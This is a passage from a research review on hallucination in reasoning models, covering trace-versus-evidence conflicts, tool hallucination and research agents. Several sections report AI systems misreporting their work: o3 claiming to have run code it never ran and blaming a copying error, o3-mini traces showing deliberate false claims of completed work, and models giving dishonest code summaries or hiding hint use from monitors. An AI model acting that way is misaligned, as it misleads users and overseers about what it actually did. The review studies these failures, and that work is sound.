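A reasoning trace also lets a model check its answer against the user's instructions, which can change the kind of error it makes. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. The request is difficult because many of the best-known computer science papers appeared at conferences rather than in journals. The models had no search tool and no option to decline, and they had to fill in every field. Niimi ran GPT-5.2 with and without reasoning, and Gemini at its highest and lowest reasoning settings. Twenty students then looked up the papers on Google Scholar.

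| Type of record | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Real paper altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
| Invented paper | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of these | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

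(The paper gives 8.8% for invented papers from GPT-5.2 without reasoning, but its own count of 20 in 250 is 8.0%.)

In one altered record, a reasoning model assigned *Autoformer*, a NeurIPS conference paper, to the journal *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, with a false issue and page numbers. An altered record like this is harder to catch than an invented one because a search for the title finds a real paper. Of the 57 papers invented with reasoning, 25 were surveys, whose titles are easy to make up for almost any topic.

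Niimi concludes that reasoning models commit fewer honest violations of the instructions but more distortions, which are harder to detect. The increase in altered records is statistically significant for both models, but the increase in invented records is significant only for Gemini. The significance tests treat the ten records in a response as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

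However, falsified records account for less than half of the improvement in following the instructions. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's violations fell by 61.6 percentage points, while altered and invented records together rose by only 8.8. Most of the remaining 52.8 points are real journal articles. If all the invented papers claimed to be journal articles, the share of supposed journal articles that were altered or invented fell from about 51% to 25% for GPT-5.2 and from 38% to 34% for Gemini.

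Without reasoning, the models were also less factual than this conclusion suggests. Only 56% of GPT-5.2's records and 63% of Gemini's were fully accurate, even when conference papers counted as correct. With reasoning, the share rose to 66% for GPT-5.2 and fell to 49% for Gemini.

Yu and colleagues examined 58 sources and found no matched comparison in which a specified change both improved a model's reasoning and made it less factual. Niimi's experiment does not provide one either. It changes only the reasoning setting, but it measures how well the two models follow an instruction rather than how well they reason, and the effect on accuracy differs between them.

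The experiment also does not identify the mechanism, because Niimi did not analyze the reasoning traces. A model might recall the conference and replace it, or it might try to recall a journal version and generate a false one. Allowing the models to return fewer than ten articles would show how much of the distortion comes from having to fill the list.

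## How a reasoning trace competes with retrieved documents

A reasoning model in a RAG system can base its final answer on the retrieved documents, its parametric knowledge and the reasoning trace it has just written. The trace usually agrees with the documents and makes them easier to use by bringing the relevant facts together. But the trace can also contain a conclusion that the documents contradict, either because the model misread a document or because the system fetched a newer one after the model reasoned. Whether the user sees the error then depends on which source the model follows.

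### One birthplace in two versions

Li, Shi and Li (2026) created such conflicts deliberately in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. For a question that depends on where the comedian Jimmy Fallon was born, they changed the birthplace in the supporting passage and had a small model, Gemma4-E4B, reason from the edited version. They then restored the original passage and asked for the answer. When the model continued from its own trace, it gave the edited birthplace, which now appeared only in the trace, but it gave the original birthplace when a new request supplied the same trace and passage.

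The researchers built such pairs from the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A language model proposed a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as another city, and the researchers substituted it throughout the supporting passages. They kept a pair only if a checking model gave the intended answer for each version, which left 683 pairs from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. Each tested model then wrote one trace from each version, and the researchers combined each trace with both versions of the evidence.

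| | Trace written from the original | Trace written from the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| **Original evidence at answer time** | Agreement | Conflict |
| **Edited evidence at answer time** | Conflict | Agreement |

They dropped any pair in which a trace left out its own version's answer or mentioned the other one, so every conflict was explicit.

The models answered in two ways. In continuation, the researchers rebuilt the reasoning prompt with the current evidence, inserted the stored trace into the part of the output reserved for reasoning, closed that part, and let the model write a short answer. In a separate answer call, they switched reasoning off and sent a new request whose user message contained the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order.

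When answering by continuation, all six models tested repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. Three of the models also answered in a separate call, using the same traces and evidence.

| Model and questions | Followed the evidence: continuation | Followed the evidence: separate call | Points gained from the trace: continuation | Points gained from the trace: separate call |
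|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% | 14.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% | 14.1 | 9.6 |

The separate call raised the share of answers that followed the evidence by 29.9 to 60.6 points. When the trace agreed with the evidence, the accuracy it added differed by at most 4.7 points between the two ways of answering (last two columns). Researchers often test whether a model uses its trace by deleting the trace and measuring the loss of accuracy. That test would show little difference between continuation and a separate call, even though they follow the evidence at very different rates when it conflicts with the trace.

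Using a larger model increased evidence-following less than making a separate call did. Among the Qwen3 models, evidence-following under continuation rose from 8.7% at 4 billion parameters to 21.4% at 32 billion on the HotpotQA pairs that all four sizes shared. With a separate call, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 60.1% of HotpotQA conflicts, but this fell to 45.5% when Li and colleagues added distractors.

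### Order, memory and the limits of the test

The separate call differs from continuation in the location of the trace, the instruction, and the order of the inputs. To isolate the effect of order, Li and colleagues moved the trace after the evidence in the separate call, so that it came last, as it does in continuation. On HotpotQA, evidence-following fell from 74.2% to 37.8% for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1% to 28.8% for Qwen3-14B. Across both datasets, the reordering accounted for 60% to 91% of the gap between the separate call and continuation for these two models. For gpt-oss-20b, it accounted for only about 13% of the gap on HotpotQA and 40% on MuSiQue, so the location of the trace and the instruction mattered more.

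Labeling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning raised evidence-following by 3.2 to 7.7 points. If models deferred to a trace because they recognized it as their own work, the label should have lowered evidence-following.

Parametric knowledge also affects the outcome. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that answered only by separate call, followed the evidence in 77.9% of conflicts when the trace contained the invented answer, but in only 38.9% when it contained the original answer. The model may well have already known the original answer, in which case its memory and the trace would both have supported that answer over the document's. Some of the difference may come from edited passages that still hinted at the original answer, and the experiment had only 149 pairs for this model.

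These conflicts are artificial. Most RAG systems do not replace a document between the reasoning and the answer, although one that searches repeatedly or reuses earlier reasoning may. The traces were also short. Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens, and gpt-oss-20b ran at low reasoning effort. A trace of several thousand tokens would put much more text between the evidence and the answer, but nobody has tested whether that makes the conflict worse. Within these limits, the causal evidence is strong because the model, question, trace and evidence all stayed the same.

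### What the answer takes from the trace

Li and colleagues also divided traces into parts, but used ordinary questions and unaltered documents. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers when two Qwen3 models received all the passages plus one of five texts.

| Text supplied with the passages | 4B, HotpotQA | 14B, HotpotQA | 4B, MuSiQue | 14B, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
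| Last line of the trace | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Trace without its last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| Sentences copied from the right passages | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| Nothing | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |

The last line alone was worth almost as much as the whole trace, which suggests that the model mainly reads off the conclusion. The 4-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from the other lines on HotpotQA. The larger model still got about two-thirds of the benefit without the last line, perhaps because the answer had already appeared in an earlier step. Copied sentences did about as well as the trace, so much of its value seems to lie in the facts it contains rather than in the reasoning. (The researchers used the dataset's annotations to choose those sentences, which a real system could not do.)

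If the answer depends mainly on the trace's conclusion, a wrong conclusion should often make the answer wrong. Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of a distractor passage and left the documents unchanged. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of the Qwen3 models' previously correct answers became wrong, and in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases the model gave the inserted title. This experiment is closer to ordinary RAG because only the trace is wrong.

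It also matters when distractors are removed. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of questions correctly when distractors were present throughout, 39.5% when they were removed only before the final answer, and 47.0% when they were removed before the model reasoned. By the time the model answers, the distractors may already have led it to a wrong conclusion, which stays in the trace after they are removed.

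The same pattern appeared when gpt-oss-20b had reasoned from distractors alone and answered wrongly. Adding the right passages but keeping the old trace corrected 4.1% of the HotpotQA errors when the model continued from the trace and 32.4% when it answered in a separate call. Writing a new trace from the right passages corrected about 50% in both cases. Filtering out bad passages is therefore much more useful before the model reasons than after.

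Telling Qwen3-14B to compare each step of its trace with the evidence, and to follow the evidence if they disagreed, did not help. The model followed the evidence in 12.9% of HotpotQA conflicts with this instruction and 14.1% without it. But the reasoning part of the output was already closed, and the model wrote only about nine more tokens, so it had no room to check the trace. When it could reason again, with the old trace placed before the evidence and presented as notes that might be outdated, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts and generated roughly twice as much text. The placement of the notes and the warning about them may also have contributed, so the new reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

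### Does the trace reveal which source won?

A reader of a trace may want to know why the model followed a document or its memory. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models 200 factual questions, half about famous people and things and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer. Two of the eight were versions of other models in the set with reasoning switched off.

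For the obscure half, the study compared two prompts. One showed the model its own earlier answer and then the contradicting document. The other told the model to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. The two pieces of written reasoning in each of these cases had an average similarity of 0.784, close to the 0.817 for pairs with the same answer. Reasoning about unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.140.

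In one pair of responses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document described as a politician. Both times the model recalled that Seki discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it then partly accepted the document's claim in one response and rejected it in the other. Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a trace presents information the model has learned about the subject, whichever source the model follows, and that monitors should read expressions of confidence instead of the argument.

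The similarity scores are weak support for that advice. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", the phrases most likely to reveal the source. The score also reflects topic more than logic, so two paragraphs about the same astronomer will score as similar even if they contradict each other. For GPT-4o, however, the reasoning did change reliably with the answer.

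A model's stated confidence carries some information about whether it knows a fact and whether it will follow a document that contradicts it, but too little to explain a particular answer. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after reasoning and before answering. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), an earlier paper by the same author, found that models resist a contradicting document more often when the fact is well known. In the later study, how well known the fact was did not predict the choice within the obscure half of the questions, but confidence did, with less confident models more likely to follow the document. Confidence also correlated with whether the model had originally known the fact, but at only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the link between confidence and choice reversed under one of the prompts.

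A model's internal trace may be more informative than the explanation it shows the user. When models with visible internal traces reversed their answers, the traces differed more (similarity 0.709) than the explanations did (0.787), though most of this difference came from 13 Gemini pairs. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a larger gap in 12 open reasoning models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and followed the hint in 10,506 cases. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

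The rate varied from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Young searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "pattern", which a long trace may contain for other reasons. A mention also doesn't prove that the hint determined the answer. In 11.8% of cases, neither text contained a keyword, so reading both would have revealed no explicit sign of the hint.

### When summaries add what the source leaves out

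Reasoning models can also depart from a document without contradicting it. In early 2025, Vectara's *Deepseek R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek V3* reported that R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of its summaries of supplied articles. Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, compared four pairs of models.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B-Preview | 3.0% → 16.1% |
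| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% → 14.3% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 1.5% → 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.3% → 1.8% |

Vectara sells RAG products and measured these rates with its own detector. To check them, the company had five people read both DeepSeek models' summaries of 50 articles for which the detector had flagged only one of the two summaries. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. But they classified 33 of R1's 46 and 7 of V3's 19 as benign, meaning that common knowledge supported the addition and a reader would accept it.

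R1 called a television show "South Korean" when the article gave only its name and hosts, and it wrote "cannabis" where a police report had "plants". These additions are unfaithful to the source but true, or very likely true. Vectara suggests that R1 is "overhelping", adding facts that seem useful even when the prompt asks it to keep to the text.

If the same proportions held for all the flagged summaries, R1's rate without benign additions would be about 4% and V3's about 2.5%. The sample was too selective for a firm estimate, but most of the gap appears to depend on whether true additions count as hallucinations. The choice of detector also matters, because some detectors miss these additions. A language-model judge with a simple prompt missed most of them, so it agreed with the human readers on only 14% of R1's summaries.

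Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning caused its hallucinations. It put R1's traces into V3's prompt, and V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Asking V3 to think step by step lowered the rate to 1.5%. Vectara infers that reasoning is not the main cause and that R1's training may be.

The result from Li and colleagues makes that inference doubtful. They found that models rely more on the document when they answer in a separate call than when they continue their own trace. Placing a trace in another model's prompt resembles the separate call, so R1's traces could have contributed to its own errors without having the same effect on V3. A fairer test would have R1 continue from traces with the unsupported additions removed.

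Results from newer tests are mixed. Vectara has since moved its leaderboard to what it describes as a larger and harder set of documents, so the 2025 rates do not carry over to current models. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared o1, o3 and GPT-5 on eight datasets with GPT-4.1, which was prompted either plainly or with one of eight reasoning strategies. GPT-5 had the best average scores on both automatic measures of faithfulness, while the prompted strategies tended to produce summaries closer to the human-written ones but less faithful to the source.

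Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, but Yuan and Zhang also varied how much reasoning a model could do. More reasoning did not reliably improve the summaries, and it sometimes made them less consistent with the source.

The effect of reasoning may depend on whether the answer is in the text. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with extended thinking on and off. On questions answerable by careful reading of the context, thinking reduced Sonnet's hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% and Opus's from 3.7% to 1.7%. On questions that required working out the consequences of an event, it raised Sonnet's rate from 19.7% to 24.0% and Opus's from 20.1% to 25.2%. The paper suggests that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. Confirming this would require finding such inventions in the traces.

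### Training that loosens the hold of the document

Vectara could only guess that R1's training was responsible, since it didn't control that training. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, in different ways and measured how closely each followed scientific papers. For each question, they also made a second version of the paper with one fact edited so that the answer changed. They call it evidence bypass when a model answers correctly from the original paper and then gives the same answer for the edited one.

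| Training | Correct on the original | Correct on the edited version | Evidence bypass | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Correct answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| A larger model's reasoning traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |

In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own responses and learns to match the larger model's next-token probabilities at each point. As accuracy on the original papers rose, the models kept more of their old answers after the evidence had changed. The bypass rate, which measures this, includes only questions that a model answered correctly from the original paper, so it covers different questions for different models. Accuracy on the edited papers does not have this problem, and it also fell.

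Bypass increased by about 5 points on questions where the untrained model, without seeing the paper, only weakly preferred the original answer, and by about 20 points where that preference was strongest. Xu and colleagues point out that when each training question comes with only one document, a model can do equally well by reading the document or by favoring an answer it already prefers, so training does not force it to read the document.

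They tested a remedy that pairs each question with two documents supporting different answers. It reduced bypass to 25.9% and kept most of the accuracy gain. In a separate run, they showed the larger model which text was critical, and bypass fell to 14.8% while accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6%. These controlled runs show that distillation can weaken a model's dependence on documents and that better training data can prevent much of this effect. The runs do not explain R1's additions, because DeepSeek trained R1 differently.

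### The same competition over images

When a model answers questions about an image, the image takes the place of the retrieved document. *Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 300 images. The reasoning models attended less to the image and more to text, and they did worse on a hallucination benchmark.

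Some of this shift happens because the trace adds tokens that share the model's attention. Suppose an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 50, and the model attends equally to every token. The image gets 95% of the attention. After a trace of 950 tokens it gets 50%, even though the model still gives each image token as much attention as any other token. This dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, found that when one reasoning model wrote its answer, less than 4% of the attention it divided between the image and the trace went to the image. For dilution alone to produce that share, the trace would need at least 24 times as many tokens as the image.

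Ma and colleagues report a correlation above 0.96 between the rates of error in the reasoning trace and in the answer. Fang and colleagues found hallucinations in most answers when the trace contained one, and in almost none when it didn't. *Reasoning Matters* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern for invented objects. None of these comparisons proves that the trace caused the error in the answer, because a cluttered image could mislead the model at both stages.

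Ma and colleagues also divided traces into segments that stayed close to the image and segments that made looser associations. The associative segments had about five times as many hallucinations. This difference is partly due to how the categories are defined, since a segment that goes beyond the image is more likely to contain something the image doesn't show. The researchers then changed how the model chose words in segments where its internal state suggested uncertainty about the image, which reduced hallucinations by about 30%.

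Kong and colleagues tried to correct the trace through training. They trained models to prefer a correct answer more strongly after a sound trace than after one without the words most closely tied to the image. For one model, R1-Onevision, the share of image descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.7% to 21.7%. With an existing method that trains on the trace and answer as a single unit, the share was 40.0%. The new method also used different training examples, so the gain may not come entirely from its treatment of the trace.

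Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study, the closest parallel to the birthplace experiment, in which Shi and colleagues replaced the image after the model had reasoned about it. A new message from the user could get the model to use the new image, even with the old reasoning still in the conversation. The model could reason further in both conditions, so the break between turns seems to matter even when a model has the chance to re-examine the image.

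## Why reasoning models invent tools and actions

Many language models can use tools, which are programs that search the web, run code or book tickets. To use one, the model writes a tool call containing the tool's name and inputs. Software around the model, called a harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. A model with tools can hallucinate about its own actions as well as about facts.

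Suppose a user asks a model to book two museum tickets, but its only tool is a calculator. The model might call a booking tool that does not exist, run the calculator even though it cannot help, or claim to have booked the tickets. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, use "tool hallucination" for inventing a tool or using an irrelevant one. *Agent-Diff* (2026) has separate categories for claiming an action that is missing from the log and for claiming that a task is complete despite evidence that it is not.

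Models seem to misuse tools more often than they invent them. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 19,574 steps taken by MiroThinker-30B, an open model for web research. It called a nonexistent tool in 3.3% of steps and used a tool for the wrong purpose in 13.3%, for example by entering a web address into a text search. Such errors often only delay the answer. On one set of questions, 37% of the steps failed in some way, but the model still answered 73% of the questions correctly.

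*StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 coding-agent runs. The share was 46.6% for failed runs and 32.3% for successful ones. Failed runs may be longer, which would give them more chances to include a hallucinated call.

### Training a model to reason about tools

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes it invent tools more often. Their benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, covers 296 tools under two conditions. In the no-tool condition, the user asks the model to use a specific tool, but it has none. For example, when asked to look up a restaurant with "get_restaurant_address", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In the distractor condition, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions,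 the model should say that it lacks the right tool. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of artificial problems that require tool calls, and tested a saved copy every 100 steps. The hallucination rate rose along with the model's score on SynTool. They also used the same data, reward and settings to train a version that called tools without reasoning first.

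| Training | Hallucination: no tool | Hallucination: distractor | SynTool score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool calls without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before tool calls | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

All the copies started from the same weights, so the training must have caused the increase, a conclusion that a comparison of released models could not establish.

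Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is more closely associated with reasoning than with reinforcement learning in general. The comparison supports this, but the model trained without reasoning also learned much less, gaining 0.06 points on SynTool compared with 0.23 for the model trained with reasoning. Some of the difference in hallucination may therefore reflect how thoroughly each model learned to call tools. Comparing saved copies of the two models with equal SynTool scores would help separate the two explanations.

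SynTool also supplies the tools needed for every problem, so training never rewarded the model for declining. If models guess because guessing is rewarded more than abstaining, this training gives them no incentive to abstain.

Training without tools can also have this effect. When Yin and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that involve no tools, hallucination again rose in both conditions as math accuracy improved. They attribute this to a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. Song and colleagues found that training on solvable math problems made models stop refusing unsolvable ones, so a reduced tendency to abstain could explain both results.

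A general decline in the model's ability to follow instructions is a less likely cause. After training on SynTool, the model's score on one instruction-following test fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

### Other ways of adding reasoning

Yin and colleagues also compared released models, including two that can reason or answer directly.

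| Ordinary → reasoning | Hallucination: no tool | Hallucination: distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
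| Kimi-K2 → Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Every hallucination rate is higher with reasoning, but some differences are tiny. With no tool, Qwen3-8B hallucinated on 16 requests with reasoning and 12 without it. In many cases, the choice of model matters more than whether it reasons. For example, Kimi-K2-Thinking hallucinated far less than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did without reasoning.

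The prompt makes the distractor rates harder to interpret. It includes an instruction to make function calls "if needed" and a format for the final answer, but no instructions for reporting that the right tool is missing. A model that tries its only tool may partly be following these instructions.

### Changes inside the trained model

To see what training had changed, Yin and colleagues compared the internal states of the model before and after it trained on GSM8K. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether a layer still treats the same inputs as similar to each other:

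CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

K is a table of the similarities between every pair of inputs before training, L is the same table after training, and HSIC measures how closely two such tables match. A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities has not changed. CKA stayed above 0.9 in all layers for math problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. Yin and colleagues infer that training on math destabilized the model's handling of tools.

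This inference has two problems. The study did not measure other kinds of text, so the change may affect anything that is not math. The model trained on SynTool also fits the explanation poorly. Its CKA fell only to about 0.86 to 0.88 in the early layers, for both tool requests and math, although its hallucination rates reached 90% and 100%. The size of the internal change therefore does not seem to determine how often a model invents tools.

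Yin and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to distinguish correct from hallucinated responses using the internal states of the GSM8K-trained model. The classifiers did best on the residual stream from layer 20 onward, but the signal was weak even there, with accuracy more than 14 percentage points above chance (about 64%). Classifiers trained on the outputs of individual attention and FFN layers averaged only 2 to 4 points above chance. The researchers did not test whether altering these states would stop the model from inventing tools.

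*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) presents the internal collapse as the mechanism and argues from this result that models should be trained to abstain. Yin and colleagues, however, acknowledge that they have no complete causal account.

### What it costs to reduce tool hallucination

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the SynTool-trained model. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered hallucination in the no-tool condition only from 90.2% to 87.5%. The second remedy, direct preference optimization, trained the model to prefer responses that stated that a tool was missing or, when the right tool was available, used it. This lowered hallucination further, to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with a distractor, but also reduced the SynTool score from 0.45 to 0.34.

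The remedy therefore reversed about 60% of the rise in hallucination, but also about half of the gain in usefulness. Yin and colleagues call this loss of usefulness unavoidable, but testing two remedies on one model is not enough to support that conclusion.

*ToolRLA* (2026), by contrast, reports that hallucinated tool calls fell from about 8% after fine-tuning to less than 1% after GRPO. Its system lists the valid tools at every step and rejects unknown tool names, and the fine-tuning data includes some examples of recovering from such errors. Reinforcement learning therefore need not increase invented calls if the system also guards against them. But checking tool names cannot stop a model from claiming to have used a tool when it made no call.

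### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of such claims by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. The version of o3 they tested had no tool for running code. When a user asked for a random 512-bit prime number, the model gave a number and claimed to have produced it with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

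Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations in which people and an AI agent questioned the models. The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini also invented actions, and reasoning models did so more often than OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

Transluce's most distinctive explanation is that the model no longer had access to its earlier reasoning, because OpenAI's system removed the reasoning trace from the conversation after each response. If the user then asked how the model had found the prime number, the conversation still contained the number but not the steps that had produced it. The model could respond that it had no record or make up a plausible method. It was trained on text written by people such as programmers, who would probably answer the same question by describing a program they had run.

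This explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by asking a model the same follow-up question with and without the trace, then comparing the number of false accounts. A missing trace also cannot explain a false claim in the model's first response, when the trace is still available.

Transluce's other proposed causes include outcome rewards, human raters who cannot check whether the model used a tool, and training with tools that are unavailable later. It did not test these causes either. Yin and colleagues have since shown that reinforcement learning can make a small model invent more tools, but they did not isolate the reward as the cause or study o3.

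Halstead and Westover propose a different explanation, based on cases in which o3-mini claimed to have completed work it had not done. In one test, they told the model to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They report that the model's reasoning traces often show intentional deception on certain difficult requests. They suggest this could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written safety rules, but also list alternative hypotheses. If a trace states that the work has not been done, a missing record cannot explain the false claim.

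The harness can also cause false claims. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), proprietary models gave 469 wrong answers in runs where no tool was executed. In 462 of these cases, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness read the final answer first and ended the run before executing the tool call, so the answer contained the result that the model expected the tool to return. Qwen2.5-14B also called tools less often with this harness (61% of runs) than with its native interface (93.5%).

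Even when the tool runs, it may return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies whether models then report the failure or make up a value. It asks models for exact values that only a tool can provide, has the tool return unusable data, and varies only the instruction about using tools.

### Where research agents make their errors

A research agent plans a report, searches the web, reads the results and writes them up, so an error can begin at any of these stages. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open systems. In one of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner writes an outline, searchers condense web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked whether each stage's output agreed with its input and kept the necessary citations.

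| Stage in AI-Q | Output with a mistake | Share of errors in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22.0% | 0% |
| Searcher: excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
| Searcher: summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

About 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation failures. The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but far fewer of the report errors were attributed to it. This may be partly because the orchestrator left out many of the faulty notes. The tracing method also contributes, because it starts from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a statistic and the orchestrator repeats it without its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The automatic labels matched human judgments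 on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between stages are unreliable.

The stage that fails also depends on the system. In TrajectoryKit, which uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, all the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations. The orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Yu and colleagues found unsupported content in 25 of 100 reports from a system using GPT-5 and in 80 of 100 from one using Step-3.5-Flash. The Step-3.5-Flash system tended to invent data when it lacked evidence for a required part of the report. The two systems also had different designs, so the models may not account for the whole gap.

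A search can fail because the agent stops too soon. Yu and colleagues found that on one set of 100 questions, GPT-5-mini stopped too soon on 75 and MiroThinker-30B on 1.

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six research agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to cause hallucinations. The agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims. In the five agents with visible plans, the main planning error was ignoring a restriction in the user's request. OpenAI's agent ignored 4% of such restrictions, and Salesforce's ignored 28%.

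Zhan and colleagues also describe a "domino effect", in which early hallucinations lead to later ones. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors they identified as sources of later ones occurred in the first third of the work. But if errors were spread evenly and linked at random, the earlier error in each pair would fall in the first third about 56% of the time (5/9). Their method also links claims when one implies the other, which can happen when an agent repeats itself. The share of planned steps that built on an earlier hallucination is more direct evidence of spreading, and it was only 0.2% to 1.8%.

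### False claims of finished work in current models

Developers now test for some of these behaviors before release. According to results presented by hugobowne, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview and earlier models requests that required a capability they lacked. Mythos Preview avoided hallucination in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often made up tool calls and results, as if a database or command line had responded. Mythos Preview stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily invent more tools, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

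Models' reports on their coding work have also become more honest. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

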